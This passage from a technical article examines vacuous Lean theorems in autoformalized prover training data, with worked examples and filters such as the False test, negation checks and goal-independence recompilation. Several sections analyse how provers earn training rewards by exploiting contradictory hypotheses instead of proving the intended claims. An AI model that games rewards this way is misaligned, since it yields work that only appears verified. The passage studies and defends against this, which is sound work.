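At x = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so no function f satisfies `hf`. Changing the hypothesis to `∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → f x / x = x ^ 2 + 1` fixes this, since f(x) = x³ + x satisfies it. Mathlib likewise defines the square root of a negative real number as 0, and according to the instructions in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, the integral of a non-integrable function is also 0.

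Developers of provers know about these problems. *MechMath* (2026) includes hints that warn its prover about truncation in the natural numbers and about untyped fractions such as `1 / 2`. *Hilbert* (2025), a system that breaks a theorem into subgoals, forbids both untyped fractions and natural-number subtraction in the subgoals it writes. But both sets of instructions make an exception for whatever the given theorem requires, because a prover may not change the theorem it has to prove. The precautions therefore keep new errors out of the proof but don't correct errors in the original statement.

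### Side conditions that clash

Sometimes the conditions are plausible one by one and impossible together. The cyclic inequality from FormalMATH, with its strictly increasing sequence that returns to its starting value, is an elementary case. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe one that takes real mathematics to recognize. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work on special functions, into Lean. One of its functions is the Fresnel integral

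$$C(z) = \int_0^z \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}t^2\right)dt.$$

Section 7.13 of the DLMF concerns an infinite set of zeros of C in the first quadrant of the complex plane, zₙ = xₙ + iyₙ for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, in order of increasing absolute value. According to formula 7.13.5, for large n the real part xₙ is close to λ = √(4n − 1), and the imaginary part yₙ is close to ln(πλ)/(πλ). The formula also includes a small correction to xₙ. An AI agent translated it as follows. (The second half of the conclusion, a similar estimate for the imaginary parts, is abbreviated.)

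```lean
theorem erf_7_13_5 (z : ℕ → ℂ)
    (hzero : ∀ n, cfresnelC (z n) = 0)
    (hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).re ∧ 0 < (z n).im)
    (hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
    (hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.re → 0 < w.im → ∃ n, z n = w) :
    (fun n ↦ (z n).re - fresnelCZeroReApprox n) =o[atTop]
      (fun n ↦ fresnelCZeroLambda n ^ (-3 : ℤ)) ∧ ...
```

The four hypotheses are that every zₙ is a zero, that every zₙ lies in the first quadrant, that the real parts strictly increase, and that the sequence contains all the zeros in that quadrant. The agent ordered the zeros by real part, whereas the DLMF orders them by absolute value. This change looks harmless because the formula makes xₙ grow with n.

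It causes a problem because the zeros come in mirror pairs. Replacing t by i·t in the integral changes t² to −t², and cosine is an even function, so C(iz) = iC(z). Also, C(z̄) is the complex conjugate of C(z). If x + iy is a zero in the first quadrant, then its conjugate x − iy is also a zero, and so is i(x − iy) = y + ix, which is the reflection of x + iy in the line x = y and also lies in the first quadrant.

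The formula gives a first zero near 1.73 + 0.31i and a hundredth near 19.98 + 0.07i. Their mirror images are near 0.31 + 1.73i and 0.07 + 19.98i. As n grows, yₙ approaches 0, so the real parts of the mirror images get arbitrarily close to 0.

That contradicts the hypotheses, because the agent assumed a list of all the zeros that starts with the leftmost one, and there is no leftmost one. By `hquad`, the first term `z 0` has a positive real part r, and by `hmono`, every other term has a larger one. But some mirror image has a real part smaller than r, and `hall` requires it to appear in the sequence.

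Restoring the DLMF's ordering would still leave the hypotheses contradictory. The zeros x + iy and y + ix have the same absolute value, and they are always distinct because C has no zeros on the diagonal except 0. (On the diagonal, t² is imaginary, so the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine and the integral cannot vanish.) A complete list of first-quadrant zeros therefore cannot be in strictly increasing order of absolute value. Allowing ties would make the hypotheses satisfiable but the theorem false, since half of the listed zeros would have real parts near 0 instead of near λ.

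The formula describes only the zeros below the diagonal, so the repair is to restrict the list to those.

```lean
    (hzero : ∀ n, cfresnelC (z n) = 0)
    (hsector : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).im ∧ (z n).im < (z n).re)
    (hinj : Function.Injective z)
    (hmono : Monotone (fun n ↦ ‖z n‖))
    (hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.im → w.im < w.re → ∃ n, z n = w)
```

`Monotone` permits ties, and `hinj` stops the list from repeating a zero. Such a list exists because any disc contains only finitely many zeros, which can be sorted by size.

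The DLMF does not state that the zₙ are all the zeros in the quadrant. The agent added `hall`, presumably because the numbering would be meaningless if the sequence could skip zeros. That is a good reason, and a reviewer who compared the hypotheses with the source one at a time would find only the ordering odd. Mei and Douglas found the contradiction only from the finished proof.

### An ill-posed source

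The last cause needs no mistake by the translator. Recall the problem about quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c with positive integer coefficients, where f(p) = f(q) = 17 and f(p + q) = 47 for primes p < q. The question is about the values f(pq). A translator who takes the conditions as hypotheses might write this:

```lean
theorem quadratic (a b c : ℤ) (p q : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
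    (hp : p.Prime) (hq : q.Prime) (hpq : p < q)
    (h₁ : a * p ^ 2 + b * p + c = 17)
    (h₂ : a * q ^ 2 + b * q + c = 17)
    (h₃ : a * (p + q) ^ 2 + b * (p + q) + c = 47) :
    (a * (p * q) ^ 2 + b * (p * q) + c) % 100 = 71 := by
  sorry
```

As before, `h₁` and `h₂` imply b = −a(p + q), which contradicts `hb`. The theorem is therefore vacuous, even though every hypothesis correctly translates the problem as worded.

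If the conditions instead define a set, as they do in the actual translation, the set is empty and the theorem is usually false. For example, it would be false that the sum or product of the set ends in 71, that the set has three elements, or that its smallest element is 77. Only a claim about every element, such as that all of them are odd, would be true, because no element violates it.

The original informal problem was sound, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute the defect to it. It comes from the 2022 Fermat Contest, a Canadian school competition. *FERMAT 2022 Problem 24* states it with integers a, b and c, of which only a has to be positive. The official solution from CEMC, the University of Waterloo centre that runs the contest, gives three functions that meet the conditions. The equation b = −a(p + q) implies f(p + q) = c, so c = 47, and then f(p) = 47 − apq = 17 gives apq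 = 30.

| p, q | f(x) | f(pq) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5x² − 25x + 47 | 77 |
| 2, 5 | 3x² − 21x + 47 | 137 |
| 3, 5 | 2x² − 16x + 47 | 257 |

The three values sum to 471, which ends in 71. None of the values itself ends in 71, so the conclusion of `quadratic` would be wrong for every function in the contest problem, but it is still provable because the hypotheses contradict each other.

Somewhere between the contest and the version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print, the condition on a spread to b and c. The Lean translation may have had a different problem. The part of it that they print requires only `a > 0`, as the contest does, but declares all the coefficients to be natural numbers, which excludes a negative b just as firmly. If the informal text in the benchmark had the contest's wording, then the fault lies with the translator's choice of number type after all. A repaired version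 uses integers and asks for the sum:

```lean
def values : Set ℤ :=
  {y | ∃ (a b c : ℤ) (p q : ℕ), 0 < a ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p < q ∧
    a * p ^ 2 + b * p + c = 17 ∧
    a * q ^ 2 + b * q + c = 17 ∧
    a * (p + q) ^ 2 + b * (p + q) + c = 47 ∧
    y = a * (p * q) ^ 2 + b * (p * q) + c}

theorem fermat_2022_24 : (∑ᶠ y ∈ values, y) % 100 = 71 := by
  sorry
```

The translation that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print also takes a product instead of a sum. Because 77 × 137 × 257 ends in 93, correcting only the number type would leave the theorem false.

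An error in the source produces a vacuous theorem only if it affects the problem's assumptions. Mei and Douglas give an example where the error is in the conclusion, which claims that a bound on Taylor polynomials holds for a large class of functions. The exponential function belongs to the class and violates the bound, so the Lean version, which is faithful to its source, is false but not vacuous.

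## Testing the hypotheses before a proof is sought

When any of these errors makes the hypotheses contradictory, `False` can usually be proved from those hypotheses. A filter can search for that proof without using the conclusion or the informal problem. This search, called the False test, has four steps for a statement with hypotheses Γ and conclusion P.

1. Keep every variable and hypothesis in Γ.
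2. Replace P with `False`.
3. Search for a proof of the new statement, up to a fixed number of attempts or a time limit.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, discard the original statement. Otherwise keep it.

For the mistranslated exercise "half of n is 3; find n", step 2 produces the theorem below, and one tactic proves it.

```lean
theorem half_of_n_false (n : ℕ) (h : 1 / 2 * n = 3) : False := by
  norm_num at h
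```

Step 2 needs some care because translators sometimes put assumptions after the colon. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a ProverBench statement whose only assumption, the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, is the left side of an implication there. A program that replaces everything after the colon deletes such assumptions along with the conclusion. It would therefore keep this vacuous theorem:

```lean
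theorem hidden (x : ℤ) : x < 0 → x > 0 → x = 7 := by
  omega
```

If a theorem's assumptions are all part of an implication to the right of the colon, replacing the whole implication with `False` removes them too. The new statement then has no hypotheses that could contradict each other, so no prover can prove it. The program should first move the assumptions to the left of the colon, which does not change the theorem, and then replace only the conclusion with `False`.

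Engineers checked hardware specifications for vacuity before neural provers existed. A chip that never issues a request meets the requirement "every request gets a reply", and vacuity detection finds properties that hold for such trivial reasons. Che and colleagues credit two papers from hardware verification, by Beer and colleagues (2001) and by Kupferman and Vardi (2003), for the vacuity check in ProofPatch, their review tool for Lean.

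### Hypothesis rejection in DeepSeek-Prover

In 2024, Xin and colleagues used the False test, which they called hypothesis rejection, to filter DeepSeek-Prover's training statements. They ran the prover on each statement with its conclusion replaced by `False` and discarded the original if the prover found a proof. For the statement that assumed three equations about every complex number, the proof was the single line `simpa using h₀ 1`.

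DeepSeek-Prover also translated the problems and graded the translations on a five-level scale, and the team dropped those graded "fair" or "poor". Grading and hypothesis rejection together left 712,073 statements, but the number removed by hypothesis rejection alone cannot be worked out from this total. The team then retrained the model on the proofs it had found, so that each new round of hypothesis rejection could use a stronger prover, and repeated the process until further rounds brought little improvement.

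Later systems from the same company reused the data. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, kept the synthetic theorems and added statements from Lean Workbook. Their description of the training data does not mention applying hypothesis rejection to the new statements or repeating it on the old ones. Ren and colleagues describe expert iteration for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as "largely aligned" with the two earlier systems, so it is unclear whether they kept the test. They list two changes to the training problems: more autoformalized and open-source problems, and subgoals taken from larger proofs.

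The subgoals are a new source of contradictions. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, sketches a proof as a series of intermediate claims. The pipeline turns each claim into a theorem in two versions, one of which takes the earlier claims as hypotheses. Suppose the problem is to show that x² = 4 if x + 3 = 5, and the sketch begins with an arithmetic error, x = 8. The version of the next theorem that assumes x = 8 is then vacuous, because x = 8 contradicts x + 3 = 5.

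```lean
theorem next_step (x : ℝ) (h₀ : x + 3 = 5) (h₁ : x = 8) : x ^ 2 = 4 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

A complete proof of the original problem cannot contain this slip, because x = 8 does not follow from x + 3 = 5. But Lean accepts the proof of `next_step` when it is stated as a separate theorem. Ren and colleagues added both versions of the subgoals to expert iteration, and they do not mention testing for contradictory hypotheses when they describe this curriculum.

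*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Meituan LongCat team, describes two checks on translated statements. Lean compiles the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a language model judges whether the statement is consistent with the informal problem. Neither check searches for a proof of `False` from the hypotheses. The system also compares each finished proof with the original statement to catch provers that alter the theorem or add axioms. A proof that exploits contradictory hypotheses passes this comparison because it leaves the theorem unchanged and adds no axioms.

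### What the test proves

If Lean accepts a proof `t` of the modified statement, then `t` is a function that takes any x and a proof of Γ(x) and returns a proof of `False`. Therefore no x satisfies Γ, and any conclusion P follows from Γ(x), both of which Lean can check.

```lean
theorem no_witness {α : Type} {Γ : α → Prop}
    (t : ∀ x, Γ x → False) : ¬ ∃ x, Γ x :=
  fun ⟨x, g⟩ => t x g

theorem any_conclusion {α : Type} {Γ P : α → Prop}
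    (t : ∀ x, Γ x → False) : ∀ x, Γ x → P x :=
  fun x g => (t x g).elim
```

A success therefore proves that the hypotheses are contradictory, whichever model found the proof, provided that the proof uses no false axioms. If the file contains a false axiom such as `halve`, the filter could discard sound statements. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so a filter can accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

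The filter must also make sure that the kernel checked the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could make a proof containing the tactic `apply?` appear successful although the kernel had never checked it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 triggered the bug in at least three claimed benchmark solutions. In a False test, which tries to prove False from a statement's hypotheses, the same bug could make the filter discard a good statement. The filter could also discard a correct theorem of non-existence, because the hypotheses of such a theorem are supposed to be contradictory.

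If the test finds no proof, the hypotheses may still be contradictory. No algorithm can decide this in general, even when Γ is a single polynomial equation with integer coefficients. Deciding whether such an equation has an integer solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that it is undecidable. An exhaustive search through all Lean proofs would eventually find a proof of `False` if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. A practical filter has to stop at some point, so it can miss contradictions that a longer search would find.

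A failed search for a contradiction still makes a statement less likely to be vacuous. If 5% of a corpus were vacuous and the test caught three quarters of those statements, removing them would lower the share to 1.3%. But any individual statement that remained could still be vacuous.

### Contradictions that the filter misses

Let q be the probability that a single attempt finds the contradiction in a vacuous statement. If attempts are independent, the statement passes a filter of k attempts with probability $(1-q)^k$. If the prover later makes n attempts at the statement during training, it finds the contradiction at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$.

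To see the effect, take a filter of 16 attempts followed by 128 attempts in training. (Goedel-Prover's eight rounds of 16 attempts would add up to 128.)

| q | Survives the filter | If it survives, exploited in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | almost 100% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 85% | 72% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The filter removes nearly all the easy contradictions. The very hard ones pass it but rarely yield a reward, so most of the rewarded vacuous statements have contradictions of intermediate difficulty. With these numbers, a vacuous statement is most likely to pass the filter and then yield a reward when q is about 1.7%, where the chance is 68%.

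The calculation assumes that q is the same in the filter and in training. It could be lower in training, where the prover may try to prove the original conclusion instead of looking for a contradiction. But q should rise as the prover improves, which is the reason to rerun the test with the newest prover in every round, as DeepSeek-Prover's loop does. Only the surviving statements need another test, because a proof of `False` remains valid.

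A project that inherits a filtered corpus loses this protection unless it tests the statements again. In single-pass proof generation, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 60.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 50.0% for its predecessor. It can presumably also find contradictions that its predecessor missed in the same statements. For reinforcement learning, the team selected about 4,500 theorems that the model proved with moderate success. A vacuous theorem meets that criterion if the model finds the contradiction in only some attempts.

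Provers also encounter bad statements during evaluation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean problem about four primes below 100, from a Numina collection where autoformalization models produced 19.7% of the problems. The prover generated a remark that the premises were contradictory because the sum of the primes "must be 17, not 190", and then proved that the sum was not 190. The paper concludes that the original theorem was unprovable, but if the premises were contradictory, it would have been provable. The remark fits better with consistent premises and a false conclusion. A proof of `False` from the premises would have shown that the theorem was vacuous.

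### Cheap tactics and neural search

The search in step 3 does not need a language model. VacuousCheck, a checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, uses only `omega` and `simp`. These tactics take little compute and, unlike sampling from a language model, give the same answer every time, but they can find only some kinds of contradiction.

| Hypotheses | What a proof of `False` requires |
|---|---|
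| `x < 0` and `x > 0`, for an integer x | linear arithmetic, which `omega` does |
| the same for a real number x | linear arithmetic over the reals, which `linarith` does but `omega` does not |
| `1 / 2 * n = 3`, for a natural number n | a calculation, which `simp` does |
| three equations for every complex z | choosing z = 1, then a calculation |
| no N' < N is a period of the word | choosing N' = 0, then a short proof |
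| a complete list of Fresnel zeros, ordered by real part | a proof about the mirror images of the zeros |

In the fourth and fifth rows, a hypothesis covers all values of a variable, but the contradiction appears only at a particular value. Neither `omega` nor `simp` searches for that value. A neural prover can guess it, and choosing 1 is the only inventive step in `simpa using h₀ 1`, but the guess can be simple. The FormalMATH problem about divisors also fails at 0, as does the hypothesis that divides f(x) by x for every real x. A checker that substituted 0 and 1 into every such hypothesis before running its tactics would probably find many of these contradictions without a neural prover.

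The Fresnel contradiction, which Mei and Douglas noticed only in a finished proof, is much harder to detect beforehand. To derive False from the hypotheses, a prover would have had to work out the mathematics unaided, starting from a definition of the integral.

ProofPatch uses more tactics than VacuousCheck. Its nine automatic provers include `nlinarith`, which extends linear arithmetic to some nonlinear problems and works over the real numbers, and `aesop`, a general proof search. Che and colleagues tested the tool on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness. Fifty-seven were synthetic, and the rest were formalizations of textbook exercises or graduate-level mathematics.

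The tool ran the False test on every statement, looked for counterexamples, and tried dropping each hypothesis in turn. It flagged 47 statements when only a counterexample or a proof of contradictory hypotheses counted as evidence. Two of these flags were wrong according to the labels, which gives a precision of 0.96. But those two statements are the number theory translations that the annotator had mislabeled, so the tool had found a real defect in both.

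Of the 47 flagged statements, 41 were false rather than vacuous. Random testing produced counterexamples to them, and the kernel confirmed every one. The other six had contradictory hypotheses. Three of those six appear to be synthetic, since the tool caught three of the four vacuous synthetic statements and made no other strict flags among the synthetic ones. It therefore seems to have found only three vacuous statements among the 1,470 others.

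That number is a lower bound, and the experiment cannot show how far it falls below the true number. Che and colleagues report that the tool flagged 5 to 8% of all unfaithful statements (its recall), where the higher figure also counts statements with an unnecessary hypothesis. Their results imply that there were roughly 900 unfaithful statements in total. Most of these had errors of other kinds, which a False test is not meant to detect. Only the four synthetic examples measure how well the tool finds vacuous statements. It found three of the four, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

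Testing with tactics is at least fast. Once Lean has loaded Mathlib, a ProofPatch probe of one statement takes a median of 0.33 seconds, though a tenth of the probes take about 2 seconds or more. At the median speed, a single process could test all 712,073 DeepSeek-Prover statements in about 65 hours, plus extra time for the slow ones. For comparison, checking one round of Goedel-Prover's proofs took 80,000 processor-hours.

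It therefore makes sense to run the tactics on everything and leave the neural prover for what remains. The prover described in *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), built for another proof assistant, Isabelle, orders its filters the same way. It generates many conjectures and has to discard the false ones before it spends time on proofs. It first runs Quickcheck, a fast counterexample finder, and uses the more computationally intensive Nitpick only if Quickcheck finds nothing. It also stores the results so that it does not test the same conjecture twice.

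### Finding a witness

A witness, meaning values that satisfy all the hypotheses, proves that they are consistent, which is the opposite of what a proof of `False` from them shows. In the exercise about t² − 12t + 180 = 160, for example, t = 2 is a witness once t is an integer, and Lean can confirm it.

```lean
example : ∃ t : ℤ, (1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) ∧ t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 :=
  ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

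The False test can help find witnesses as well as contradictions. In an online discussion among Isabelle users, Alex Weisberger asked how to detect theorems whose assumptions cannot be satisfied. Another participant suggested replacing the conclusion with `False` and running Nitpick. Because `False` never holds, a counterexample to the modified theorem is a witness for Γ. For example, x = 0 is a witness for the assumption that a real number x is less than 1.

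Another participant had once generated conjectures by algorithm and found that most were vacuous. He filtered them by running Quickcheck and Nitpick on the premises. Quickcheck tries many values, including random ones. Nitpick is a model finder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that it translates the problem into a simpler logic and uses a SAT solver (a program for problems about true-or-false variables) to look for a finite structure with the required properties.

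Trying values works well for loose conditions such as x < 1 but badly for equations. For example, a program might test the original form of the 2022 Fermat Contest problem about quadratics by drawing the coefficients a, b and c from −50 to 50 and the primes p < q from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Only three of the roughly 6.2 million combinations satisfy the conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' counterexample checker tries small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10, which contain no solution because every solution has c = 47.

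Hypotheses about real numbers and functions are also difficult to test. An exact value such as 5π/3 satisfies tan θ = −√3, but a decimal approximation does not. If the hypothesis is that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all real x and y, the zero function is an easy guess, but confirming that it works requires a proof, because no number of test values can cover every case.

Theorems about abstract structures are harder still to test, because a witness has to include the structure itself. For a theorem about a group in which some elements do not commute, the group of permutations of three objects is a witness, and a program can check all six permutations. But a finite search cannot produce an infinite-dimensional space, so someone has to define the space in Lean and prove that it has every property the theorem assumes. If Mathlib lacks the necessary theory, this can take longer than writing the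 theorem. One example is the Wolf spaces, which the LeBrun–Salamon team has yet to construct in Lean.

Lean's type system makes automatic search harder because the type of one variable can depend on the value of another. A function from `Fin n` to the real numbers, for example, is a list of n numbers, so a model finder has to choose n and the list together. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that adapting tools like Nitpick to such systems remains challenging. They mention Chako, which connects Lean to the model finder Nunchaku, as recent progress.

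A witness can also come from a degenerate case, such as n = 0 in the cyclic inequality, so a useful search has to be limited to the cases the source is meant to cover.

A pipeline could require a witness satisfying the hypotheses of every statement, instead of only discarding statements with a proof of `False`. This would remove every vacuous statement, but also every non-existence theorem written with the conclusion `False` and many sound theorems about abstract structures. The remaining corpus would be weighted even more heavily toward equations and small numbers. A less wasteful policy is to label each statement contradictory, satisfiable or unknown, and run further neural search only on the unknown ones.

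## Detecting contradictions from proofs already found

The False test requires extra computation on top of a pipeline's ordinary training. But that training also produces evidence about whether a statement's hypotheses are contradictory, both from attempts to disprove the statement and from proofs of it.

### Searching for the opposite conclusion

To avoid wasting attempts on false statements, Xin and colleagues searched simultaneously for a proof of P and a proof of ¬P from the same hypotheses Γ for every translated statement. Each search had up to k attempts, and both stopped as soon as either succeeded. They write that a success on one side shows "the unprovability of the other".

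That is correct if Γ has a witness, because P cannot be both true and false at that witness. If Γ has no witness, both searches can succeed, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The informal problem has a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), where a, b and c are nonzero. The task is to prove that its determinant D satisfies D² = 154.

```lean
example (D : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ a b c : ℝ, a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0 ∧ c ≠ 0 →
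      Matrix.det ![![a, b, c], ![1, 4, 9], ![3, 1, 2]] = D) :
    D ^ 2 = 154 := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `h₀` is that the determinant has the same value D for all nonzero a, b and c. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when a, b and c are all 1, and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. So D would have to be both 13 and 12. A prover can derive both D² = 154 and D² ≠ 154 from this contradiction.

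DeepSeek-Prover's False test caught this statement. When the test misses a contradiction in a statement, that statement counts as a theorem if the prover proves P first and as false if it proves ¬P first. Xin and colleagues also trained on proofs of negations, so the contradictory hypotheses end up in the training data either way.

The table shows the four possible cases, with examples about a natural number n. The last column is the negation of the whole statement, "some x satisfies Γ and not P".

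| Case | Example | P provable from Γ | ¬P provable from Γ | Whole negation provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ is unsatisfiable | if `1 / 2 * n = 3`, then `n = 6` | yes | yes | no |
| P is always true under Γ | if `n + 3 = 9`, then `n = 6` | yes | no | no |
| P is never true under Γ | if `n + 3 = 9`, then `n = 5` | no | yes | yes |
| P is sometimes true under Γ | if `n / 2 = 3`, then `n = 6` | no | no | yes |

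(For harder statements, "yes" means only that the claim is true. A proof may be out of reach, or in rare cases may not exist.)

The bottom row is a problem for the dual search even when the hypotheses are consistent. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected determinant statement, in which a, b and c are variables of the theorem and D is defined as the determinant. The corrected theorem is false, because D² is 169 when a = b = c = 1. But D² is 154 when b = c = 1 and a = 14 − √154, so ¬P doesn't follow from the hypotheses either. Both searches would use up all their attempts. The same would happen with the LEAN-GAP exercise on powers of 1 + p, which fails for n = 1 and holds for every larger n.

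### Negating the whole statement

A theorem is false if its hypotheses hold somewhere and its conclusion fails there. The negation that expresses this puts the variables and hypotheses inside the negation sign:

$$\neg\forall x\,(\Gamma(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \exists x\,(\Gamma(x) \wedge \neg P(x)).$$

For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues used this form and illustrate it with a false claim about the number 4.

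```lean
theorem fourIsPrime (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) : a.Prime := by sorry

theorem fourIsPrimeNeg : ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime := by sorry
```

A proof of the second theorem shows that a counterexample exists, which rules out vacuity. If a statement is vacuous, its whole negation is false, so no search will prove that negation.

Developers who negate only the conclusion can mistake a vacuous statement for a false one. Negating the whole statement avoids this mistake, but every vacuous statement then passes the test and counts as proved once the prover finds the contradiction.

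Negating the whole statement seems to be more common. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to move "every original parameter, typeclass binder, and hypothesis inside the negation". The checker also accepts an equivalent form with the negation pushed inward, but the prompt recommends the outer negation because it works reliably when the type of one variable depends on another. The prompt allows the model to attempt a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation, not merely because the theorem looks hard.

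*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning into Lean, also negates the whole statement. Its pipeline gives the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 two attempts at each statement and two at its negation, then sorts the results into proved, refuted and inconclusive. *FaithformBench* describes these outcomes as mutually exclusive, which is correct when the whole statement is negated. But a vacuous statement can only be proved or inconclusive, so a translation with contradictory hypotheses can get the same result as a correct one.

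Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a similar filter for their *FormalMATH* benchmark. They construct the negation of each statement with rules such as De Morgan's laws, and discard the statement if a prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proves the negation. Those rules turn "every x that satisfies Γ satisfies P" into "some x satisfies Γ and not P", which suggests that they negate the whole statement rather than only its conclusion. Their printed example, the claim that a certain set of numbers is not {6, 9, 15}, cannot confirm this because it has no variables or hypotheses to the left of the colon, so both forms of negation are the same.

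The filter removed 1.6% of all the translated statements, or about one in twenty of those that reached it. FormalMATH still contains the vacuous problem about a sequence summed over the divisors of n, whose hypothesis fails at n = 0. The filter could never have removed this problem if it used the whole negation, and if it negated only the conclusion, the prover would have had to derive the contradiction from the case n = 0. Twelve experts at the level of olympiad medalists then reviewed the remaining statements and did not remove the problem either.

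Lin and colleagues applied their negation test to statements that the prover had failed to solve, so the test would have missed any vacuous statement that the prover had already solved by finding the contradiction. They also collected new training statements from failed proofs, using a Lean tactic that turns an unsolved goal and its assumptions into a separate theorem. Because such a goal might be false, they also included its negation.

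That precaution does not help if the failed proof introduced a false intermediate claim, such as x = 8 in a problem with x + 3 = 5. The extracted hypotheses then contradict each other. If the negation has the form in the `fourIsPrimeNeg` example, it cannot be proved, and the prover can earn a reward only by proving the vacuous original.

Combined totals of proofs and disproofs are ambiguous for the same reason. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports that more than 20,000 processor-days of search proved or disproved 17% of the statements in Lean-Workbook-Plus. Disproving a whole statement shows that its hypotheses are consistent, but disproving only the conclusion would leave open whether the statement is false or vacuous.

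Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, use both forms to find errors in informal proofs of Euclid's propositions. Their system can refute a step by proving its negation from the hypotheses, or by finding a configuration of points and lines that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the step. In one example, a language model's proof about isosceles triangles claims that a certain angle is a right angle, and the system proves from the hypotheses that it is not. This refutes the step because isosceles triangles exist. If the hypotheses were impossible to satisfy, the same kind of proof would show nothing about the step. A violating configuration avoids this problem because it also shows that the hypotheses can be satisfied.

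### When both conclusions have proofs

An advantage of negating only the conclusion is that if a prover finds a proof `p` of P and a proof `q` of ¬P from the same hypotheses, Lean can combine them into a proof of `False`.

```lean
theorem clash {α : Type} {Γ P : α → Prop}
    (p : ∀ x, Γ x → P x) (q : ∀ x, Γ x → ¬ P x) :
    ∀ x, Γ x → False :=
  fun x g => q x g (p x g)
```

DeepSeek-Prover's dual search never produces such a pair because it is designed to stop at the first success. Letting the other search continue would reveal some of the contradictions that the False test missed. But for a theorem with consistent hypotheses, the search for ¬P is bound to fail, so it would use up all k attempts, which Xin and colleagues wanted to save.

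Developers could save compute by continuing the second search on only a random sample of the solved statements. Every pair of opposite proofs in the sample would confirm that a statement is vacuous, and the frequency of these pairs would give a lower bound on the share of vacuous statements among the solved ones. If the first proof is of ¬P, developers can also look for a witness for Γ. Since ¬P follows from Γ, any witness is a counterexample, so the statement is false and not vacuous.

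A second search is often unnecessary, because the first proof also works for the opposite conclusion. In the exercise about half of n, for example, `norm_num at h` would close the goal whether it was `n = 6` or `n ≠ 6`.

### Recompiling a proof with an arbitrary conclusion

Mei and Douglas use this idea in their translation of the DLMF, the reference work on special functions. After an agent proves a theorem, their checker replaces the conclusion with a proposition named `VacQ` and tries to compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof is goal-independent, and the theorem loses its "verified" label.

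`VacQ` is opaque, meaning that Lean cannot unfold its definition. A proof of `VacQ` therefore remains valid if any other proposition replaces `VacQ`. The example below makes `VacQ` a variable, which has the same effect.

```lean
theorem probe (VacQ : Prop) (n : ℕ) (h : 1 / 2 * n = 3) : VacQ := by
  norm_num at h

theorem no_such_n (n : ℕ) (h : 1 / 2 * n = 3) : False :=
  probe False n h
```

The second theorem is what the False test is designed to find, and it took no further search. The `exfalso` proof that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe for the olympiad problem about ubiquitous words would also compile with `VacQ`.

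Mei and Douglas call contradictory hypotheses only "the most likely cause" of a goal-independent proof. Replacing `VacQ` with `False` gives a proof of `False`, but that proof may depend on something other than the hypotheses, such as a false axiom or a `sorry`.

The proof can also cite an earlier theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`. Mei and Douglas's library contains 1,326 of the DLMF's numbered equations, of which 1,142 have complete proofs. If one of the other 184 is false, a later proof that cites it could derive `False` from consistent hypotheses.

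The axiom and kernel checks used in the False test also rule out these other sources, because Lean lists `sorry` among a proof's axioms even if it occurs in a cited theorem. If the recompiled proof passes these checks, the theorem's hypotheses are certainly contradictory, though they are meant to be if the theorem states that something does not exist.

### Contradictions that recompilation misses

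A proof that fails to compile with `VacQ` may still depend on a contradiction, for example if the conclusion has two parts and the prover splits it before using the hypotheses.

```lean
theorem two_parts (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) :
    x = 1 ∧ x = 2 := by
  constructor
  · exfalso
    linarith
  · exfalso
    linarith
```

The tactic `constructor` turns the goal "A and B" into separate goals A and B. When the conclusion is `VacQ`, there is nothing to split, so `constructor` fails and the proof does not compile. The checker therefore would not flag the theorem, even though each half of its proof derives `False` from `h₁` and `h₂`. The checker would have flagged it if the prover had written `exfalso` and `linarith` without splitting the goal first.

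The vacuous Fresnel theorem also has a two-part conclusion. The check would have missed a proof that used the contradiction separately for each part.

A more thorough checker could repeat the replacement inside the proof. After `constructor`, it would replace each of the two new goals with `VacQ` and recompile each branch. It would have to track assumptions that the proof adds, because an ordinary proof by contradiction also reaches `False` using such an assumption. Only a derivation of `False` from the theorem's own hypotheses shows that the theorem is vacuous.

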